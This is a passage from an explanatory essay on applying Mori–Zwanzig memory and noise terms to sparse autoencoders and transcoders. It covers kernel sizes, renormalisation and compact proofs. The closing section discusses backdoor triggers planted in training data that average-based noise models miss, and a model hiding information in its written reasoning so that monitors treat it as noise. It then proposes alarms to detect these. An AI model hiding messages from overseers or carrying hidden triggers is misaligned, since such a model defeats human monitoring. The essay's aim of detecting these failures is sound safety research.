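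Memory weights and transcoder weights measure different things. In the two-variable example, the memory weight 0.06 covers only influence that enters b, stays there for a step and returns to a. Influence that remains in a belongs to the Markov term of each step. Transcoder training doesn't make this distinction, so the matrix D(1→3) can include anything about the first layer's latents that helps predict the third MLP's output, even if the effect really passes through latents in the second layer.

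For a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, the per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to latents in the first layer that write to all later layers, so a chain of present-to-present effects now looks like long memory. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the shorter graph cannot show Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, as the per-layer graph did. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer version misrepresents it.

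The error depends on a, so an intervention on a can change it. With the projection that sets b to zero, the noise term in the example is 0.25, 0.15 and 0.09 in the first three steps, whatever the values of a. One can therefore copy this noise term from the original run, keep the memory term, and still get the correct 3.035 after changing a(0) to 2. Copying the whole contribution of b gives the wrong result because it includes b's response to the old values of a.

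A transcoder's error would be safe to copy in the same way only if it did not depend on the latents that the researcher changes. Training does not ensure this, because it minimises the error on ordinary text, without changing any latents. The growing discrepancies in the perturbation tests suggest that the error does depend on these latents.

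## Fitting memory and noise terms to unexplained activations

If a dictionary's errors depend on the latents, researchers could try to learn this dependence instead of copying the errors as constants. Based on the Mori–Zwanzig equation, they could predict each layer's latents from those of the previous layer, then add the latents of earlier layers and see how much the prediction improves. The improvement measures memory, and whatever remains unpredictable is noise.

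A brief literature search found no published case of this test, although someone may have run it. The closest result is from Engels and colleagues, who predicted SAE errors by going back only one step in the network and did not establish memory.

### What the test involves

Suppose that a language model has an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Attention lets each position read from earlier ones, so the present state consists of the latents at the current position and all earlier ones. The test then has four steps:

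1. Predict the latents at one layer from those at the previous layer, using the same position and the earlier ones. This prediction is the Markov term.
2. Fit what remains to the latents of earlier layers, going back one layer at a time. These fits are the memory terms.
3. Measure the improvement on text that played no part in the fitting. The part that no term predicts is the noise term.
4. Change a latent in the original model and see whether the fitted equation predicts how later latents respond.

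A researcher who follows a single position would instead count the latents at earlier positions as history.

Suppose the previous layer's latents explain 80 per cent of the variance of the next layer's latents, and adding the earlier layers raises this to 88 per cent. The full activations at the previous layer would explain 100 per cent, since the next layer has no other input. The discarded part therefore accounts for 20 percentage points, of which 8 are memory and 12 are noise.

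The possible results have different implications:

| Result on new text | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The previous layer's latents explain nearly everything | The dictionary needs no memory term |
| Earlier latents help more than a larger regression on the previous layer does | The proposal has support |
| A larger regression on the previous layer helps just as much | The apparent memory came from a poor fit |
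| Earlier latents add little and much remains unexplained | The latents' history does not contain the missing information in a usable form |

In a fair comparison, the memoryless regression has as many parameters as the one with memory. Otherwise its poor fit can be mistaken for evidence of memory, as happened with the straight-line fit to the cycle 1, 2, −3.

The regression must not be too powerful either. A transformer normally contains no random numbers, so the text determines every activation. If the first layer's latents identify the words, a large enough regression on the whole history could predict every activation by recomputing the network. The noise term would then vanish, but the result would explain nothing. The measured memory therefore depends on the limit set on the regression's size, and researchers would have to report how the result changes with this limit.

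The intervention is the most important step, because a regression learns correlations. In Jung's two-variable example, a kernel fitted to correlations reproduced the undisturbed motion but tripled the response to a constant force. A memory term for latents could fail the same way if, for example, two latents usually appear together but neither affects the other. The baseline is the local replacement model with its copied errors. If memory terms predicted ordinary text well but did no better than copied errors after an intervention, this would count heavily against the proposal, since copied errors are already exact on the original prompt.

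### An SAE is not a projection

The derivation of the Mori–Zwanzig equation requires a projection that is linear and that changes nothing further when applied a second time. An SAE's reconstruction generally has neither property. With the small dictionary from before, whose columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), keeping only the largest latent reconstructs (3, 0) and (0, 2) perfectly. A linear operation would then also return their sum, (3, 2), unchanged. But (3, 2) activates the third latent most strongly, so the reconstruction is (2.04, 2.72). If the two largest latents are kept instead, (3, 1) becomes (4.56, 2.08), and a second pass turns this into (7.2, 3.52). A trained SAE would do much better, but training does not require a second pass to leave the reconstruction unchanged.

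One can avoid this obstacle because the Mori–Zwanzig projection acts on functions of the state, not on the state itself, and the resolved variables may be nonlinear functions of the state. The latents can therefore be the resolved variables, with a regression on them as the projection, as in the fluid models. The discarded part is then everything about the next layer that the regression fails to predict, rather than the reconstruction error. It may be small even for an SAE with a large reconstruction error, if later latents do not respond to that error, and it may be large for an SAE with a small one.

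Differences between layers make the memory kernel harder to estimate. Physicists can estimate one kernel by averaging over many starting times, because the laws of motion stay the same. Venturi and Li's layer-wise equation needs a different kernel for every pair of layers, and a separate model of the noise.

The objections of Widder and Schilling to Mori's equation apply here too, so a good fit would say little about mechanism by itself.

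### The size of the kernels

A model with 26 layers, such as the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, has 325 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. If each layer has an SAE with 16,384 latents, a dense kernel has one weight for every combination of an earlier and a later latent, which is 268 million weights per pair of layers and about 87 billion in total. The 25 pairs of neighbouring layers belong to the Markov term, but the other 300 still need about 81 billion weights. The reduced description would therefore have about 40 times as many parameters as the model.

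Restrictions on the kernels can make this number much smaller:

| Form of the kernels | Weights to fit |
|---|---|
| Dense, all 325 pairs | 87 billion |
| Dense, at most three layers back | 19 billion |
| Rank 100 for each pair of layers | 1.1 billion |
| 50 inputs per latent from each earlier layer | 270 million |
| 100 extra variables carried from layer to layer | 85 million |

A kernel of rank 100 compresses the earlier latents into 100 numbers and uses those numbers to compute their effect on the later latents. The architecture gives some reason to expect low rank because, at a single position, effects between layers pass through an activation vector, which has only 2,304 entries in this model. But a rank of 2,304 would still require 25 billion weights, and nobody knows whether a rank of 100 would be enough.

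The sparse version is closer to a readable circuit, but it requires first finding the 50 inputs that matter for each latent. The version with extra variables needs the fewest weights because all pairs of layers share the same 100 variables, which each layer's latents write to and later latents read from. Physicists replace an exponential kernel with added variables in the same way. But the extra variables need not correspond to anything a person can recognise, and researchers introduced SAEs to avoid working with such variables.

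These counts cover a single position. Fitting a separate kernel for each of the last 100 positions would multiply most of the counts by 100. Using the attention patterns recorded from the original model avoids this increase, but the reduced model then cannot predict how those patterns would change.

Data for common latents would be plentiful, since every token of text provides an example for all 325 pairs of layers. Rare latents are harder to fit. Suppose two unrelated latents are each active on one token in a million. A billion tokens contain about a thousand examples of each but probably none of both together, so the data provide almost no evidence of how they combine.

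The more slowly the network erases discarded information, the further back the kernels must reach. In the two-variable example, a factor of 0.6 per layer leaves 0.6 per cent of the information after ten layers, so the kernels can be cut off there. A factor of 0.99 leaves 78 per cent after 25 layers, and no cutoff within the model is safe. Slow decay would favour the version with extra variables, because its size does not depend on how long each variable keeps its value.

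### Summarising the details or improving the dictionary

Memory terms would be unnecessary if the discarded details could not affect the behaviour of interest. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to establish when this is so by using renormalisation, a family of methods physicists use to describe the same system at different scales. One step of renormalisation averages over the finest details and then rescales the remaining quantities so that the coarser description makes the same large-scale predictions. Repeating the step shows which quantities grow in importance (called "relevant") and which fade (called "irrelevant").

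In a neural network, one possible scale is the fineness of the dictionary. As an SAE grows, a latent for scientists may split into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Other possible scales are the length of text over which a feature stays constant and the amount of variance along a direction. Greenspan and colleagues do not expect a single correct scale, and they think finding suitable ones is largely an empirical task.

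Their main goal is separation of scales: given the coarse description, changing only the discarded details should not alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. They also want the coarse variables to summarise everything about the finer ones that matters for this behaviour, which they compare to the Markov property. The Mori–Zwanzig memory and noise terms would then be small enough to drop. The regression test could show that a particular dictionary lacks this property. If earlier latents clearly improve the prediction of an important later one, the present latents are not a sufficient summary.

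Greenspan and colleagues also give an example from physics in which coarse-graining goes wrong. The Ising model is a grid of small magnets that each point up or down. If we remove some of the magnets by summing over their possible directions, the exact description of the rest contains couplings between magnets that are far apart. Deleting these couplings makes the description simple again but no longer exact. A memory term arises in much the same way, but it links distant times or layers instead of distant places.

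So far, the successes come from idealised cases. One study reviewed by Greenspan and colleagues treats a very wide network as a sum of patterns and removes those that the network has too little data to learn. For many real data sets, the simplified theory still predicts how the network's error falls as the amount of data grows. Another study represents images of handwritten digits by correlations among at most three points, and a classifier can still recognise digits generated from these correlations. Neither study bounds what a large language model might do. Greenspan and colleagues present a research agenda and acknowledge that guarantees for simple models may weaken in realistic ones.

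How much detail an explanation should cover is partly a choice. Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the paper's co-authors, writes in *Dmitry's Koan* that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Simple statistics of three- or four-token sequences account for almost all of a large language model's improvement in loss over an untrained model, but nobody would say that they explain the model. A complete explanation would have to include every accident of training, such as a circuit that memorises one example or a quotation from obscure fan fiction.

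Vaintrob suggests choosing the precision using weaker versions of the same model, such as checkpoints saved during training. To study a finding at a given loss, one looks for it in the checkpoint with that loss. Checkpoints could also help decide what belongs in a noise term. If a replacement model has the same loss as a checkpoint from halfway through training, one could check whether it mainly lacks what the original model learned in the second half. If it also lacks abilities the checkpoint already had, the remainder contains more than fine detail.

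Engels and colleagues would rather improve the dictionary. They found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly, and concluded that there is room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger", perhaps with a penalty other than sparsity.

For interpretability, this approach has a clear advantage over fitting kernels. If a missing variable causes the memory, adding it removes the memory and gives a person a new variable to examine, whereas a kernel with millions of weights only improves the prediction. In the molecular models, too, memory terms helped least where the states were already good. The memory test could help identify what a dictionary lacks. If a few directions account for most of a kernel, they are good candidates for new variables, and the kernel would be needed only until better latents were found.

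### Small errors and weak guarantees

Work on formal proofs shows what happens when one assumes the worst about everything an explanation leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. It attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

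One can prove how accurate such a model is by checking all 16.8 million possible inputs, but this is impractical for larger models. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use the explanation to skip most of the checking. For each part that the explanation does not cover, the proof assumes the value that does the most damage. The average results were:

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
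|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse attention, copying and the skip connection separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how these parts work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from deviations | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs have to make more pessimistic assumptions.

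Separating averages from deviations doubled the guarantee. To see why, suppose one part of a model contributes −y and another contributes y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is −1 or 1. The sum is never below −1. Taking the worst value of each part separately gives −10 − 1 = −11, because this combines y = 10 in one part with y = 0 in the other. Moving the average of the second part for each y into the first part turns the two parts into 0 and z, and the bound becomes exactly −1. This average is Zwanzig's projection onto y. The guarantee improves because predicting as much as possible from the kept variable leaves only the remainder to be bounded by its worst case.

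The approach broke down when errors passed through several steps. In the matrix that determines the models' attention, the largest component is about 620 times as large as the next one, so keeping only this component causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

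The same would happen over many layers. If each of 26 layers adds an error of 5 per cent and all the errors reinforce each other, the total error is 256 per cent. If the errors are random and unrelated, the total is typically about 26 per cent. We can use the smaller number in a proof only if we can show that the errors do not reinforce each other. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors don't.

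A memory term could provide some of the missing structure, since a proof would then have to assume the worst only about the remaining noise. But the proof must hold for every input, and a regression is only accurate on average, so one would still need a bound on the fitted term's error. Obtaining such bounds for much larger models is also the main difficulty for the scale-aware programme. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases, which would be easier to obtain but would no longer protect against exceptional inputs.

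### Rare behaviour in the noise term

A noise term fitted to ordinary text has the same weakness. Modellers usually match its variance, which rare events hardly affect. Suppose the unexplained part of a latent normally has a standard deviation of 1, but a trigger phrase planted in the training data, which occurs once in a million tokens, shifts it by 10. The shift adds only 0.0001 to a variance of 1, so no average measure of quality would show that the noise model had missed it. Gaussian noise with this variance would produce such a shift less than once in 10²² tokens, but the real network would produce it about a million times in a trillion tokens.

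For many purposes, a modeller can ignore an event this rare. A climate model is useful even if it gets one rainstorm in a million wrong. But a safety assessor may be looking for such an event, for instance a model behaving badly only when its input contains a certain phrase. Choosing an explanation's precision by its effect on average loss does not help, because a dangerous behaviour may affect the loss as little as a memorised quotation does. Greenspan and colleagues warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour.

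The inputs may also change after the fitting. Attackers look for inputs on which a safeguard fails, and people use models for tasks that were rare in the training text. These tasks may depend on different directions, as in Yan and colleagues' networks. Greenspan and colleagues add that assumptions of independence or Gaussian noise can fail when the inputs change. They also mention that a model might hide information in the apparently random words of its written reasoning. A regression would classify that information as noise, although another model might be able to read it.

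Researchers can make these failures less likely by reporting the largest remainders as well as the average, and by searching for inputs that make the remainder large. Bushnaq and colleagues did a similar search for the most damaging way to remove parts of a network. Greenspan and colleagues also point to Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's work on estimating the probability of rare outputs without waiting for them to occur.

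A noise model could also serve as an alarm. While the original network runs, one can subtract the predicted latents from the actual ones to get the remainder for every token. A shift of 10 standard deviations in the remainder would stand out even if nobody could explain it. The threshold would have to depend on the context, because SAE errors are consistently larger on some tokens than on others. The alarm would still miss a trigger that works through a remainder of ordinary size in an unusual direction, unless the noise model also describes which directions normally occur together.
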